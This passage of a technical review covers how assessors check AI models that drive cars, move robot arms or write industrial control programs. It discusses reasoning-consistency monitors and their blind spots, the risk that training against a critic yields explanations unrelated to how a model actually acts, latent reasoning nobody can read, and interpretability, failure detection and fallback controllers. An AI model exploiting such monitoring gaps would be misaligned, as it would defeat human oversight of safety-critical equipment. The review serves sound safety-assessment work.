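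The harder problem is that people, not software, picked out the reliable statements. The 50 unreliable ones accompanied 8 of the 17 unsafe trajectories in the full set. A car that correctly carries out a mistaken intention passes the consistency check, so a working system would also need an automatic test of whether each statement fits the scene. The consistency check could also miss silent failures like those Mayumu and colleagues found in R1, because a path can get worse while the unchanged text still roughly describes it.

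Yu and colleagues ran the monitor on recorded plans, so nobody yet knows whether acting on its alarms would make driving safer. One person labelled most of the pairs. NVIDIA released a successor, Alpamayo 2 Super, in August 2026, but nobody has published results for the monitor on that model. The evidence so far supports using such a monitor to find plans worth reviewing, and perhaps as one input to a fallback system, but not counting it as a safety function.

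### Training for faithful reasoning

Foutter and colleagues try to prevent inconsistency during training. They first compared Alpamayo's performance on 200 scenes before and after reinforcement learning. The later version often planned better paths even where its reasoning had stayed the same or worsened. Rewarding good driving is evidently not enough to produce good explanations.

Their own model writes a description of the scene, a justification and a short driving decision before it plans a path. A separate model called Pinocchio, the critic, checks five links in this chain:

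- from the images to the description
- from the description to the justification
- from the justification to the decision
- from the decision to the path
- from the justification directly to the path

For each link, the critic estimates the probability *c* that the two parts are consistent. Apart from a small term for keeping to the format, the reward in training is

reward = −(path error) + Σ *λ* log *c*

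The sum runs over the five links, and *λ* sets the weight of consistency relative to accurate driving. If the critic gives a link a 90 percent probability of being sound, log *c* is about −0.1. At 10 percent, it is about −2.3. A plain contradiction therefore adds more than twenty times the penalty of a link that is probably sound.

On about 20,000 driving scenes from Germany, 61.4 percent of the trained model's outputs passed all five checks, compared with 43.4 percent for a version rewarded only for accurate paths. The average path error rose slightly, from 4.17 to 4.32 metres. Nearly two in five of the trained model's outputs still contained a contradiction. The grades may make the method look better than it is, because Gemini 3.1 Pro both labelled the critic's training examples and graded the final results. Human annotators agreed with Gemini on 87 to 95 percent of the judgements, depending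 on the link.

Foutter and colleagues edited 66 scenes to add dangers such as fires, falling cyclists and oncoming vehicles. The model's reasoning and path both responded properly in 7.6 percent of the scenes, compared with 4.6 percent for Alpamayo 1.5. They present this as a 1.6-fold improvement, but it amounts to about five scenes instead of three. The test mainly shows that all the models coped poorly with rare hazards.

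Even a perfect score on the five checks would not prove that the reasoning is faithful, because the model may still plan the path without using its stated reasoning. Training against a critic could even teach it to write better commentary on paths it chose in some other way. A supplier that trains for consistency should rerun the interventions on the finished model. If changing "keep lane" to "turn right" doesn't change the path, the training has improved the text without making the model use it to plan.

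Rewarding consistency may also weaken a model's understanding. On *CausalDriveBench*, Alpamayo 1.5 scored 36.9 percent, while a general-purpose model from the family it builds on scored 70.6 percent. OpenREAD, another driving model, scored only 2.3 percentage points below its own base model. Chembu and colleagues suspect that Alpamayo's score fell because NVIDIA rewards agreement between its reasoning and its path, which favours explanations of ordinary driving over correct answers about unusual situations. They compared only three training methods and retrained no models, so this remains a hypothesis.

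### Reasoning that is no longer written down

The text edits described above work only if the model writes its reasons in words. Developers of driving models have reason to abandon written reasoning, because text takes time to generate and describes distances and movements imprecisely. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey by NVIDIA researchers covering 130 methods, finds that written reasoning is still the most common kind. But substantial groups of methods now use predicted images of the road ahead, or hidden numerical states that nobody can read.

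The survey reports that OneVL, which replaces written reasoning with six hidden positions, scored 88.84 on a planning benchmark and took 4.46 seconds, while the version that wrote out its reasoning scored 88.29 and took 6.58 seconds. Other developers use written reasoning only as a training aid and then teach the model to act without it, or let the model decide in which scenes to write out its reasoning. Tang and colleagues argue that a hidden state can be valuable if it improves driving, even if people can't read it.

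An approver therefore needs to know whether, and in which situations, the version for sale still writes the stated reasons that the supplier tested. When it writes none, a tester can still remove objects from the images but can't reverse a stated reason, and a monitor can't compare the reasons with the path. To find out what happened between the image and the movement, the tester has to intervene on the model's hidden states.

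## Examining the model's internal computation

A model turns a camera image into a movement by computing a long series of intermediate numbers, called activations. One layer of the part that processes images and text produces 2,048 activations per token in π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, robot models from Physical Intelligence and NVIDIA. A tester with access to the model can record these numbers, look for information in them, and overwrite them to see whether the movement changes.

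### Input attribution

Input attribution measures how much each part of an input affected the output. Suppose a robot arm has to close a red valve. The tester covers one square of the camera image at a time, runs the model again and measures how far the planned path moves. If covering the valve shifts the path by 12 centimetres and covering the wall behind it shifts it by 1 millimetre, the valve affected the plan far more than the wall did. A faster method uses the gradient, which estimates how much a tiny change in each pixel would change the output, but this is a poor way to predict the effect of removing the valve from the image.

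In *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) masked parts of what ACT, a small robot model that takes no instructions, could see. Hiding the area where most of the work happens reduced its success from 100 to 10 percent on one two-armed task and from 78 to 20 percent on another. ACT evidently relies on seeing that area, but the test doesn't show which object in it matters.

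Testers can also remove or change words in the instruction. Deleting the instruction reduced π0.5's success from 91.0 to 31.6 percent when the scene made the goal fairly obvious, and from 92.6 to 5.8 percent when the scene left the goal open. These drops show that the instruction affects what π0.5 does. But when Grant and colleagues told it not to do a task, it did the task anyway in 29 of 30 runs. An operator who types "do not open the valve" needs evidence that the model will follow the instruction, not just that the words affect its movement.

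### Linear probes

A probe is a simple formula that estimates a known quantity from a model's activations. A linear probe has the form

*φ*(*z*) = *w*ᵀ*z* + *b*

Here *z* is the list of activations, *w* is a list of weights of the same length, and *b* is an offset. The expression *w*ᵀ*z* means multiplying each activation by its weight and adding the results. To build a probe for the height of a robot's gripper, a tester records activations when the height is known, then chooses the *w* and *b* that give the smallest squared error. If there were only two activations, 0.5 and 2.0, with weights of 6 and 8 and an offset of 5, the probe's estimate would be 3 + 16 + 5 = 24 centimetres.

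In *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Buurmeijer, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026) fitted linear probes to four VLAs. The probes could recover information about both the robot's state and its actions, though the state was generally easier to recover.

A probe can pick up information that is present in the model's activations but has no effect on the movement. Similarly, an engineer may be able to tell a pump's speed from its hum, even though the pump's controller does not use the sound.

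Grant and colleagues studied five vision-language-action models. A probe on the late layers of each model could classify the type of instruction the model had received, such as correct, empty or negated, with over 99 percent accuracy. But when the scene made the task clear, most of the models acted much the same whatever the instruction.

They infer that the models' grounding, the link between words and scene, is intact and that the fault lies later, in the part that produces actions. Huang and colleagues had attributed similar failures to changes in how the model processes images. The probe cannot settle this disagreement, because a model can recognise a type of instruction without locating the object correctly. To settle it, a tester would need a probe for the object's position, and then an experiment that changes the position the model has computed.

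### Activation patching

Activation patching tests whether particular activations cause a behaviour, by copying them from one run into another. For example:

1. Run the model with the instruction "put the cup on the left shelf" and save its activations.
2. Run it on the same scene with "right shelf" and measure how far its planned movement is from the correct movement to the left shelf.
3. Run it with "right shelf" again, but replace the activations at one layer with the saved ones.
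4. Subtract the error in step 2 from the error in step 3.

If the error falls from 0.30 to 0.10, the effect is −0.20, and that layer carries information about left and right. If the error doesn't change, either the layer doesn't carry that information or another route through the model makes up for the change.

Grant and colleagues extended patching to whole tasks. They first observed that a trained robot model could put a can of soup in a basket, but dropped the can on the floor when they moved the basket five centimetres. To find out whether such models direct the robot to an object or to a location, they recorded activations during one task and inserted them at every step of a different task in a different scene.

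With the inserted activations, π0.5's actions resembled the recorded task more than the instructed one in 99.6 percent of the comparisons that were not near ties. The figure was 96.4 percent for OpenVLA-OFT, but 57.0 percent for GR00T N1.5 and 52.1 percent for SmolVLA, close to the 50 percent expected by chance. On a real UR10e arm, π0.5 carried out the recorded task in 26 of 26 runs in one direction and 18 of 26 in the other. With random activations of the same size, it did so in 1 of 48 runs. When the researchers moved the object 10 to 15 centimetres, the arm went to the old position in all 50 runs and sometimes closed on empty space.

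Grant and colleagues conclude that the models select movements tied to fixed positions in the workspace. Their π0.5 experiment is weaker evidence for this than it appears. They inserted recorded activations into layers 16 and 17 of an 18-layer action head, at every action position and every step. Little computation remains between those layers and the movement, so we would expect the robot to replay the recorded movement. Without the inserted activations, the real arm went to the moved object. The experiment shows that the late activations encode a destination, but it doesn't show that the unmodified model's movements are independent of where objects are.

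Their experiments on earlier stages are more informative. In SmolVLA, inserting activations into the action head made the robot reach to the wrong place, while inserting them into the part that processes images and text mostly made it stall. In four of five models, editing that part restored the choice of goal when the instruction was missing, but equally large random edits did not. This suggests that a robot that picks the wrong object may need a different repair from one that chooses the right object but reaches to the wrong place.

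In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, Wulff and Cangelosi (2026) looked for the layers where π0.5 and GR00T N1.7 process instructions. They took 10,000 moments from recorded simulated tasks and changed the instruction in five ways: using a synonym, using a more general word, reversing a direction, naming an absent object, and deleting the instruction entirely. In GR00T, reversing a direction had the largest effect, mostly in early layers. Naming an absent object had almost the same effect as using a synonym. A robot told to fetch an absent object might therefore reach for another one, although the study did not carry out either model's planned actions.

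Patching one layer takes a full run of the model, so Wulff and Cangelosi first estimated the effects from gradients, a method called attribution patching. They then patched some layers to check the estimates. The estimates closely matched the measurements for GR00T (*r* = 0.946) but were almost uncorrelated with them for π0.5 (*r* = 0.089). At several π0.5 layers, attribution patching predicted that reversing a direction would have almost no effect, but patching showed a large effect. A supplier who presents a map of the layers that matter should say which method produced it and show that the method works on that model.

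Even genuine patching can mislead. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) describes a counterexample by Makelov and colleagues, in which a patch changed a language model's answer through a route that was inactive in normal use, so it did not reveal how the model normally reached its answer. Conversely, if a model computes the distance to a person in two places, disabling either one alone changes nothing, and a tester may wrongly conclude that neither matters.

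### Steering

Steering adds something to the activations to change the model's behaviour while it runs. Buurmeijer and colleagues use a probe to decide what to add:

*z*′ = *z* + (*c* − *φ*(*z*)) *w* / ‖*w*‖²

The target reading is *c*, and ‖*w*‖² is the sum of the squared weights. Suppose the gripper from the earlier example has to stay below a shelf at 14 centimetres, so *c* is 14. The probe reads 24, so *c* minus the reading is −10. The weights 6 and 8 give ‖*w*‖² = 100, so the formula subtracts 0.6 from the first activation and 0.8 from the second. The activations become −0.1 and 1.2, and the probe now reads −0.6 + 9.6 + 5 = 14 centimetres.

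The formula guarantees the probe's reading but not the gripper's height, which changes only if later layers use the same information. Buurmeijer and colleagues tested this on π0.5 in simulation and on a real robot. Steering kept the behaviour within the chosen limits more often and added about 1 percent to the computing time, and the robot could still do its tasks. A conventional limiter on the gripper's commands would enforce the shelf height without relying on the probe.

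In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025) chose which activations to change by their apparent meaning. Each unit in certain layers pushes the model towards particular tokens. The researchers collected units whose top tokens related to "slow" or "fast" and set those units to a fixed value. They tested this in simulation on ten tasks with OpenVLA, an open robot model with 7 billion parameters. Setting the "fast" units produced movements 27.73 percent larger on average than setting the "slow" ones.

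On a real UR5 arm running π0-FAST, a related model, only two of the four kinds of steering worked. Steering with the "low" units produced the lowest paths, and steering with the "slow" units produced the slowest movements, but the "high" and "fast" units gave about the same results as no steering. Häon and colleagues suggest that the model's normal movements may already count as high and fast. Each condition had ten runs. In the speed test, the robot carried out only the unsteered commands, and the researchers compared what the steered commands would have done. That test therefore doesn't show how a steered arm behaves once its own movements change the model's camera images.

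Such research can also guide retraining. In *Mechanistic Finetuning of Vision-Language-Action Models via Few-Shot Demonstrations*, Mitra, Luo and colleagues (2025) studied attention heads, the components that combine information from different tokens. They looked for heads whose activations were similar whenever a task called for similar movements, then retrained the 20 best heads and some neighbouring layers, using 20 demonstrations per task. With π0 on a real arm, success at pressing a button rose to 75 percent, compared with 45 percent for standard retraining. With π0.5, their method reached 85 percent and standard retraining reached 90 percent.

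This does not prove that the selected heads contain the skill. In a test on placing a marker in a mug, retraining parts of the heads alone gave 10 percent success. Retraining the neighbouring layers as well raised it to 80 percent.

### Sparse autoencoders

Probes and steering start with a quantity that a person has chosen. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) looks for quantities without being told what to find. It approximates the activations *h* as a sum of a few patterns from a large dictionary:

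*h* ≈ *b* + *Dz*

The columns of *D* are the patterns, called features. The numbers in *z* give the strength of each feature, and most of them are zero. Training minimises the squared difference between the two sides plus a penalty for using many features at once. For example, as a robot lowers a glass onto a table, the SAE might represent the model's activations as 0.9 of one feature, 0.6 of a second and 0.2 of a third. A person then compares the moments when each feature is strong and might name them "gripper closed", "moving down" and "near the table edge".

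Grant and colleagues trained more than 520 sparse autoencoders on five vision-language-action models and named 79 concepts. They acknowledge that some features correspond to general movements without a clear meaning. Switching off single features had no effect in between 28 and 92 percent of concept-task combinations, probably because several features represent the same concept.

Feature labels can mislead. A feature that activates most strongly on pictures of drinking glasses may respond to anything transparent, or to the corner of the table where the glasses usually stood. Lamsiyah and colleagues, who surveyed 138 studies of SAEs in language processing, also describe absorption, in which a specialised feature takes over some of the cases a broader feature should cover. For example, a "person nearby" feature could stay at zero when a "child nearby" feature is active, and a monitor that checked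 only the "person nearby" feature would miss the child.

Some common quality scores don't detect such problems. In several tests covered by the survey, SAEs scored about as well on models with random parameters as on trained ones. A better test is to predict from the label when the feature will be active, then check the prediction on new examples that include near misses. For a feature labeled "person nearby", the near misses should include mannequins, posters and coats on hooks.

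### How much remains unexplained

An SAE leaves out part of a model's activations, and that part can be essential to a robot's movement. Grant and colleagues averaged π0.5's activations over the 50 steps of a planned movement and trained SAEs that reproduced over 95 percent of the variation in those averages. When they replaced the model's activations with the reconstructions, task success fell from 89.9 to 3.3 percent. Averaging had removed the differences between approaching an object, gripping it and finishing the task. In a comparison of the two methods, success was 81 percent with SAEs that handled each step separately.

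The original OpenVLA encodes each action as seven tokens, each with 256 possible values. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) reproduced 87 to 96 percent of the variation in its activations, but replacing the activations with the SAEs' output at any layer except the last reduced the success rate to zero. A small error could make the model choose the wrong value, and errors accumulated over the seven tokens. The percentage of variation that SAEs reproduce therefore doesn't measure how much of the robot's behavior they explain.

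To avoid this damage, testers can keep the unexplained remainder and change only the feature they are studying, as Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend for measuring a feature's effect. But the unexplained remainder then still influences the movement.

None of these studies reports what share of a robot model's computation researchers understand. Each follows a few chosen quantities through some of the model's layers, mostly in simulated tabletop tasks. Grant and colleagues ran over 420,000 simulated episodes but tested only one model on a real robot arm, using one pair of tasks.

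### Language models in 2026

Research on language models began earlier and offers more methods, but its results are mixed too. According to Lamsiyah and colleagues, SAEs are useful for exploring a model when researchers don't know what to look for. When the target is known, simpler methods often do as well or better. In one benchmark on making a model answer in a chosen language, steering along the difference between average activations scored 84.5, and a version based on SAE features scored 42.3. The two used different layers, which may account for some of the gap. In another comparison, probes on SAE features lost much of their apparent advantage once researchers gave ordinary probes equally good inputs.

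These comparisons used small open models such as Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, so an assessor cannot use the results to judge how well the methods work on the largest commercial models.

*Neural Representations as New Modes of Interactivity* (2026) describes two newer methods that turn activations directly into sentences. In a natural language autoencoder, one model describes the activations in words and is rewarded when they can be rebuilt from its description. An activation oracle is a model trained to answer questions about another model's activations, such as "is there a person in the scene?". An operator would find such answers much easier to read than a list of features. But a second language model wrote them, so an assessor should test them in the same way as a model's stated reasons, by changing the scene or the activations.

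### Detecting failures from internal activity

A monitor can use activations to predict that a robot is about to fail, even if nobody can explain the failure. *SAFE* (2025) found that when the vision-language-action model (VLA) π0-FAST was failing, its activations moved into the same "failure zone" for quite different tasks. Detectors trained on activations from π0-FAST and other VLAs rated a failed run as more likely to fail than a successful one 81 to 82% of the time on simulated tasks they had seen, and 77 to 78% of the time on new ones. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

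SAFE needs examples of failures to learn from. *VLA-FAIL* (2026) avoids this requirement by flagging activations that differ from those the model produces on its training data, as well as plans that contradict the previous plan.

*Progress Probes* (Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues, 2026) also uses only successful runs. Its linear probe estimates what fraction of the task remains. If successful runs take 100 steps on average, 0.4 of the task should remain at step 60. If the probe reads 0.7, the robot is 0.3 behind. The monitor raises an alarm when this gap passes a threshold. In simulation with π0.5, the probe scored 0.909 out of 1 on the same measure as SAFE. With false alarms in 5 percent of successful runs, it had caught 19 percent of failures halfway through the task and 64 percent by the end.

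On a real arm, the probe's scores for telling good moments from bad ones ranged from 0.92 for moving an open bag of candy to 0.26 for pouring coffee beans, which is worse than guessing. Bhardwaj and colleagues suspect that spilled beans are too small in the image to change the model's activations much. But the probe scored 0.84 on the coffee task when they left that task out of its training. With only 20 runs per task, neither coffee score is reliable. Even so, a detector that reads the model's activations can miss events that barely change them.

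An alarm is most useful when it comes before the mistake. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector called VLA-TuG, trained on the moments leading up to failures. The table shows the percentage of failures it caught in time, averaged over false alarm rates from 0 to 40 percent. Random alarms would average about 20 percent at best.

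| Test | Familiar tasks | New tasks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| π0.5, ten simulated tasks | 75.1 | 47.9 |
| GR00T N1.7, ten simulated tasks | 70.5 | 47.4 |
| Larger simulated set, new tasks need a new skill | 67.8 | 39.0 |
| Real robot | 47.6 | 25.8 |

VLA-TuG also comes with a statistical guarantee. The user sets a maximum false alarm rate and a minimum share of failures to catch in time, and the software either finds a threshold that meets both limits with 90 percent confidence or reports that it can't. It found no such threshold in 4 to 7 of 14 trials, depending on the limits. When it found one, both limits held every time on familiar tasks, but on new tasks the false alarm limit held in only 40 to 86 percent of cases. The guarantee assumes that future runs resemble the calibration runs, a condition that Ladkin and Littlewood also place on failure-free running.

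Podolinsky and colleagues also calculate how likely an alarm is to be right. If a robot fails in a fraction *p* of its runs, the detector catches at least a fraction *β* of failures, and it raises false alarms in at most a fraction *α* of successful runs, then

probability that an alarm is right ≥ *pβ* / (*pβ* + (1 − *p*)*α*)

Suppose *β* is 0.6 and *α* is 0.2. If a robot fails in one run in ten, at least 25 percent of alarms are correct. If it fails in one run in a hundred, that minimum drops to about 3 percent. A detector that is helpful on an unreliable research robot could therefore stop a reliable industrial robot mostly because of false alarms.

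VLA-TuG takes 0.12 milliseconds per step, so speed is not an obstacle. It also predicts which of ten types of failure is coming, such as a failed grasp. This prediction could help a robot choose between retrying and stopping, but an engineer can't learn from it why the grasp is going wrong.

### Access to the model

Anyone who can run a model and control its inputs can cover parts of an image or change an instruction. Probes, patching, steering and SAEs also require access to the activations, so in practice an assessor needs the model's weights or help from someone who has them. An online service that returns only text or commands is not enough. An assessor could ask the supplier to run agreed tests and hand over the recordings, but should then choose the scenes and keep some secret until the test.

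The results also apply only to one version of a model. Häon and colleagues found that the meaning of a unit can shift between models and tasks, so a unit that means "up" in one model or task may act differently in another. After retraining, the probes must be refitted and the detectors need new thresholds.

### What an assessor may conclude

A finding can support some claims more strongly than others. The table applies the grading that Lamsiyah and colleagues propose for language models to claims a robot supplier might make.

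| Claim | Weak support | Stronger support |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "This feature detects people near the arm" | A label based on the images that activate it most | Correct on new images, including posters, mannequins and partly hidden people |
| "The arm stops because of this feature" | The feature is active whenever the arm stops | Removing the person or the feature prevents the stop, equally large random changes don't, and testers have checked for other routes |
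| "This detector warns of failures" | It separates good and bad runs in its training data | Known error rates on new tasks, and better results than a simple timer |
| "Steering keeps the arm slow" | A few successful demonstrations | Better results than a speed limit in the prompt, with no harm to other behaviour |

Strong evidence for one of these claims can establish the cause of a specific failure. Suppose a robot arm drops parts outside a bin that has been moved. A probe shows that the model's activations encode the bin's new position, and patching shows that its action head still uses the old one. When the tester corrects that value, the parts land in the bin. An assessor may then conclude that this version of the model has this fault, and ask the supplier to retrain it with bins in many positions and repeat the tests.

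If the retrained model passes, the assessor has good evidence about bins in the positions tested, less about boxes, and none about a wet floor. Even if the assessor had found no fault in the first place, the model could still have one, because the search covers only the quantities someone thought to probe and the features an SAE found. A dangerous behaviour may depend on parts of the computation that the search missed, or on a combination of features that look harmless separately.

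## Checking outputs when the model itself cannot be explained

A search of a model's internals can miss a dangerous behaviour, so engineers also use a separate, simpler tool to check the model's outputs before they reach the equipment. This doesn't require them to understand the model. The tool can check a program, a plan or a rule before the plant starts, but it has to check movements while the model is running and finish within milliseconds.

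Checking outputs only makes sense if the checker is easier to trust than the model. Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that this is true of mathematical proofs. A language model may write nonsense when it attempts a proof, but the checker rejects any invalid proof and the model has to try again. The checker is a small, verified program, and nobody needs to know how the model found the proof.

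### From a request to a verified controller

A programmable logic controller (PLC) works in scan cycles. In each cycle it reads its inputs, runs its program from top to bottom and sets its outputs. Suppose an engineer asks a language model for a program that starts a pump when a tank is less than 40 percent full and stops it above 80 percent. The engineer adds that the pump must never run while the inlet valve is closed. The model writes three instructions:

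1. If the inlet valve is closed, switch the pump off.
2. If the level is below 40 percent, switch the pump on.
3. If the level is above 80 percent, switch the pump off.

The program compiles, and it passes a test with the valve closed and the tank half full. The engineer then runs a model checker, a tool that examines every state the program can reach. (The "model" here is a mathematical description of the program, not a language model.) The tool finds a violation when the valve is closed and the level is 30 percent, because the second instruction switches the pump back on. It returns this case as a counterexample. Given this counterexample, the language model moves the valve instruction to the end, and the model checker then finds no violation. The engineer now knows that the rule holds for all inputs, without knowing why the language model chose either order.

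*SemaPLC* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares several systems that automate this loop. LLM4PLC feeds the results of a compiler and a model checker back to the language model, with guidance from a user. Agents4PLC runs a model checker called PLCverif without that guidance. The paper's own system, also called SemaPLC, relies more on execution. It loads the program onto a running controller, forces inputs to chosen values and compares the outputs with the requirement.

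One test came from a coking refinery. The program had to use a set point of 500 when the flow was low and 2,500 when the flow transmitter failed, with the failure taking priority. Agents4PLC wrote a program that compiled, but a later instruction overwrote the failure value when both conditions held, much like the pump example. SemaPLC's first version also compiled, but it used 2,500 in both cases, so when the software forced a low flow, the output was 2,500 instead of 500. The language model then made the set point depend on the cause, and the program gave the right value for each condition when the test was repeated. This was a test rather than a proof, so it covers only the inputs that SemaPLC tried.

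SemaPLC cancels all earlier results whenever the language model edits the program. Without this precaution, a program could pass its checks and then change.

Tu and colleagues used PLCverif to check 117 small programs independently, and they hid its rules from the systems. The table shows the percentage of programs that passed.

| System | Average over seven language models | With GPT-5.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
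| Language model without added tools | 55.3 | 71.8 |
| LLM4PLC | 30.2 | 44.4 |
| AutoPLC | 62.4 | 79.5 |
| Agents4PLC | 63.9 | 78.6 |
| SemaPLC | 72.6 | 82.1 |

A program passed if it satisfied at least 80 percent of its rules, whereas an approver would normally insist on every safety rule. However, the judge counted a rule as failed whenever it could not reach a verdict. In a larger collection of SemaPLC's programs, it reached no verdict on any of the 174 rules for programs with timers. Plants often need timers, for example to stop a pump after 30 seconds without flow.

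The systems did worse when the new program had to work inside an existing plant project. On 65 such tasks, SemaPLC's outputs scored 52.2 out of 100 for agreement with a reference program, and the best competing system scored 31.4. The checks accounted for much of the score. With one language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, SemaPLC scored 23.1 with no checks, 43.7 after it reviewed the program against the requirement and compiled it, and 54.1 when it also ran the program. But 24.4 percent of the final comparisons still showed a wrong value, mostly when a measurement had gone beyond its limits, which is when safety logic matters most.

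Model checkers also have limits. *ESBMC-PLC+* (Dantas, 2026) describes PLCverif, a model checker that CERN, the European physics laboratory, developed and has used since 2019. PLCverif cannot read ladder diagrams, the most common PLC notation, and its main proof engine gives only bounded proofs, which cover a fixed number of scan cycles. If a cycle takes 10 milliseconds, a proof for 1,000 cycles covers ten seconds. Dantas's own tool removes this limit with *k*-induction. It proves that the rule holds for the first *k* cycles, and that any *k* consecutive cycles that obey the rule are followed by another that does. Together, these prove that the rule holds however long the controller runs.

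Engineers can check a plan in a similar way. If a language model proposes to close the inlet valve, open the drain and start the pump, the checker predicts the state of the plant after each step and rejects the third. The check depends on an accurate description of what each step does. If a valve sometimes sticks open, a checker that assumes it always closes may approve a plan that fails in the real plant.

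### Translating a requirement into temporal logic

A model checker cannot use the sentence "the pump never runs while the inlet valve is closed". Someone, or a language model, has to translate it into temporal logic, which adds statements about time to ordinary logic. G means "at every moment", F means "now or at some later moment", → means "if … then" and ¬ means "not". A correct translation is

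G(*closed* → ¬*pump*)

At every moment, if the valve is closed, the pump is off. A subtly wrong translation is

G(*closed* → F ¬*pump*)

This formula requires only that the pump be off now or later. Suppose the valve closes at cycle 100 and the pump runs for another 360,000 cycles before stopping, an hour at 10 milliseconds per cycle. The correct formula fails at cycle 100, but the wrong one holds because the pump eventually stops. A model checker would therefore prove the wrong formula for a program that lets the pump run dry for an hour.

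Even the first formula may not be what the engineer meant. A large valve can take ten seconds to move, during which it is neither fully open nor fully closed. G(*closed* → ¬*pump*) allows the pump to run against a valve that is 5 percent open, but the stricter rule G(*pump* → *open*) forbids this. The original sentence doesn't specify which rule the plant needs, so someone who knows the pump has to decide.

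A translation can also be true only because its conditions can never be met. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) describes a translation model that received the false claim "3ˣ = 5, so 3ˣ⁺² = 51" (the right answer is 45). The model declared *x* to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so a prover could prove the translated claim. A rule in a plant would have the same flaw if it applied only when the valve was closed and the level read above 100 percent, and the sensor never read above 100.

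Such errors are common. Tolmach and Klaus cite a system that translated graduate-level mathematics into a proof language. 89.5 percent of its translations compiled, but only 60.5 percent were faithful. In another benchmark, language models' formal descriptions of real server software scored nearly 100 percent on syntax but about 46 percent on matching the code. Plant rules are usually shorter than either kind of text, so these rates may not apply to them.

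People make the same mistakes. PLC engineers audited the 117 tasks in the study by Tu and colleagues and found faulty checks in 43 of them. Reviewers then corrected wrong constants, contradictions and rules that were true of any program. The tasks came from an earlier published benchmark, so anyone who used it before the corrections measured success partly against faulty checks.

An engineer who can't read temporal logic can still check a translation through examples. Software can generate short histories of the plant, some that the formula allows and some that it forbids, for the engineer to judge. The history with an hour of dry running would expose the misplaced F. The engineer should also use the model checker to find at least one history in which the rule's condition comes true, and insert a deliberate fault into the program to see whether the rule catches it.

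### The falling cost of proof

Until recently, proofs about a whole program took too much work for most projects. Tolmach and Klaus give the example of seL4, an operating system kernel of about 8,700 lines that has been proved to meet its specification. The proof took 20 person-years.

In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reported that its language model Claude had written proofs for 123 open-source libraries in a project with the company Theorem. The libraries already had fuzz tests, which feed a program large numbers of generated inputs and watch for crashes. The project turned these tests into formal statements, and Claude proved that no input within a size limit makes the program crash. According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), the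 limit was 64 megabytes and the proofs came to about 180 million lines. A program of 18,000 machine instructions needed about 600,000 lines, or 33 per instruction. That is too much text for people to review, so the proof checker does it instead.

The work also uncovered hundreds of bugs that the fuzz tests had missed. The proofs apply to the compiled code, so nobody has to trust the compiler. The proofs still rely on a mathematical description of the processor and the operating system, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) points out.

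Other projects show the same trend. Theorem reports that AI translated all 1,276 statements of a textbook from one proof language to another with about two person-days of human effort, and estimates that people alone would have needed 2.75 person-years. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes a proof that covers a complete Linux program on x86, a much more common processor type than the one in Anthropic's project. *Lean Squad* (Syme, 2026), which is closer to physical control, reports that an automated system proved more than 1,200 theorems about three existing programs and found real bugs in a drone autopilot.

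These results show that proofs can take little effort when someone has already stated what to prove. Someone can state that a program must not crash without knowing what the program is for, but a pump controller that never crashes can still flood a building. Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's version of the compression software zlib follows its published standard, but few plants have requirements that precise. Tolmach and Klaus conclude that writing the specification is now the bottleneck. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, adds that people mean many different things by "formally verified" and that such systems can still have bugs. An approver who hears the phrase should ask for the list of proved properties and the assumptions behind them.

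Neither a certificate for the software that runs a model nor a proof about that software covers the model's behaviour. A checker for a vision-language-action (VLA) model therefore has to judge each movement as the model outputs it.

### Simplex: handing over to a trusted controller

The Simplex design combines a complex controller, a simple one and a switch. The complex controller, in this case the language model or VLA, normally runs the equipment. The simple one can only bring the equipment to a safe state, but engineers can analyse it completely. The switch monitors the equipment and hands control to the simple controller while there is still time to reach a safe state.

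Suppose a language model controls the flow into a tank, and the simple controller can only close the inlet. The valve takes 10 seconds to close, and at full flow the level rises by 0.5 percentage points a second, so the level can rise by up to 5 points while the valve closes. If the switch checks the level once a second, it may react up to a second late, which adds another 0.5 points. To keep the level from passing 100 percent, the switch must act at 94.5 percent or lower. The calculation uses only the valve's closing time, the largest possible inflow and the time between checks, so it holds whatever the model does.

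The designer must also decide when the model may take over again. If the switch returned control to the model at 94.4 percent, the two controllers could alternate every few seconds. Waiting until the level drops to 85 percent prevents this.

For cars, Yu and colleagues mention monitors that compare a planned trajectory with the predicted movements of other road users and hand control to a fallback controller if they detect a hazard. Their own check of whether a model's words match its trajectory could also trigger the handover. Both checks are less certain than the tank calculation, which relies on a pipe's maximum flow, because a prediction of what another driver will do can be wrong.

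Simplex also requires a safe state that the simple controller can reach from wherever it takes over. A tank is safe once its inlet is closed, but a car stopped in a motorway lane is still in danger, and a drone falls if its motors are switched off.

### Control barrier functions

A Simplex switch discards the model's command. A safety filter based on a control barrier function changes the command only as much as necessary. The function *h* measures the safety margin. It is positive when the equipment is in a safe state and zero at the edge of safety. The filter enforces the condition

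d*h*/d*t* ≥ −*αh*

Here d*h*/d*t* is the rate at which the margin changes, and *α* (alpha) is a positive number the designer chooses. The margin may shrink, but no faster than *α* times its current size. As the margin approaches zero, the permitted rate of shrinking also approaches zero, so the equipment never crosses the edge.

Consider a vehicle that must stay at least 2 metres from a wall. If *d* is its distance from the wall, the margin is *h* = *d* − 2. When the vehicle approaches at speed *v*, the margin shrinks at that speed, so d*h*/d*t* = −*v*. The condition becomes *v* ≤ *α*(*d* − 2). With *α* = 0.5 per second, the filter allows these speeds:

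| Distance from the wall | Margin *h* | Highest speed allowed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 32 m | 30 m | 15 m/s |
| 12 m | 10 m | 5 m/s |
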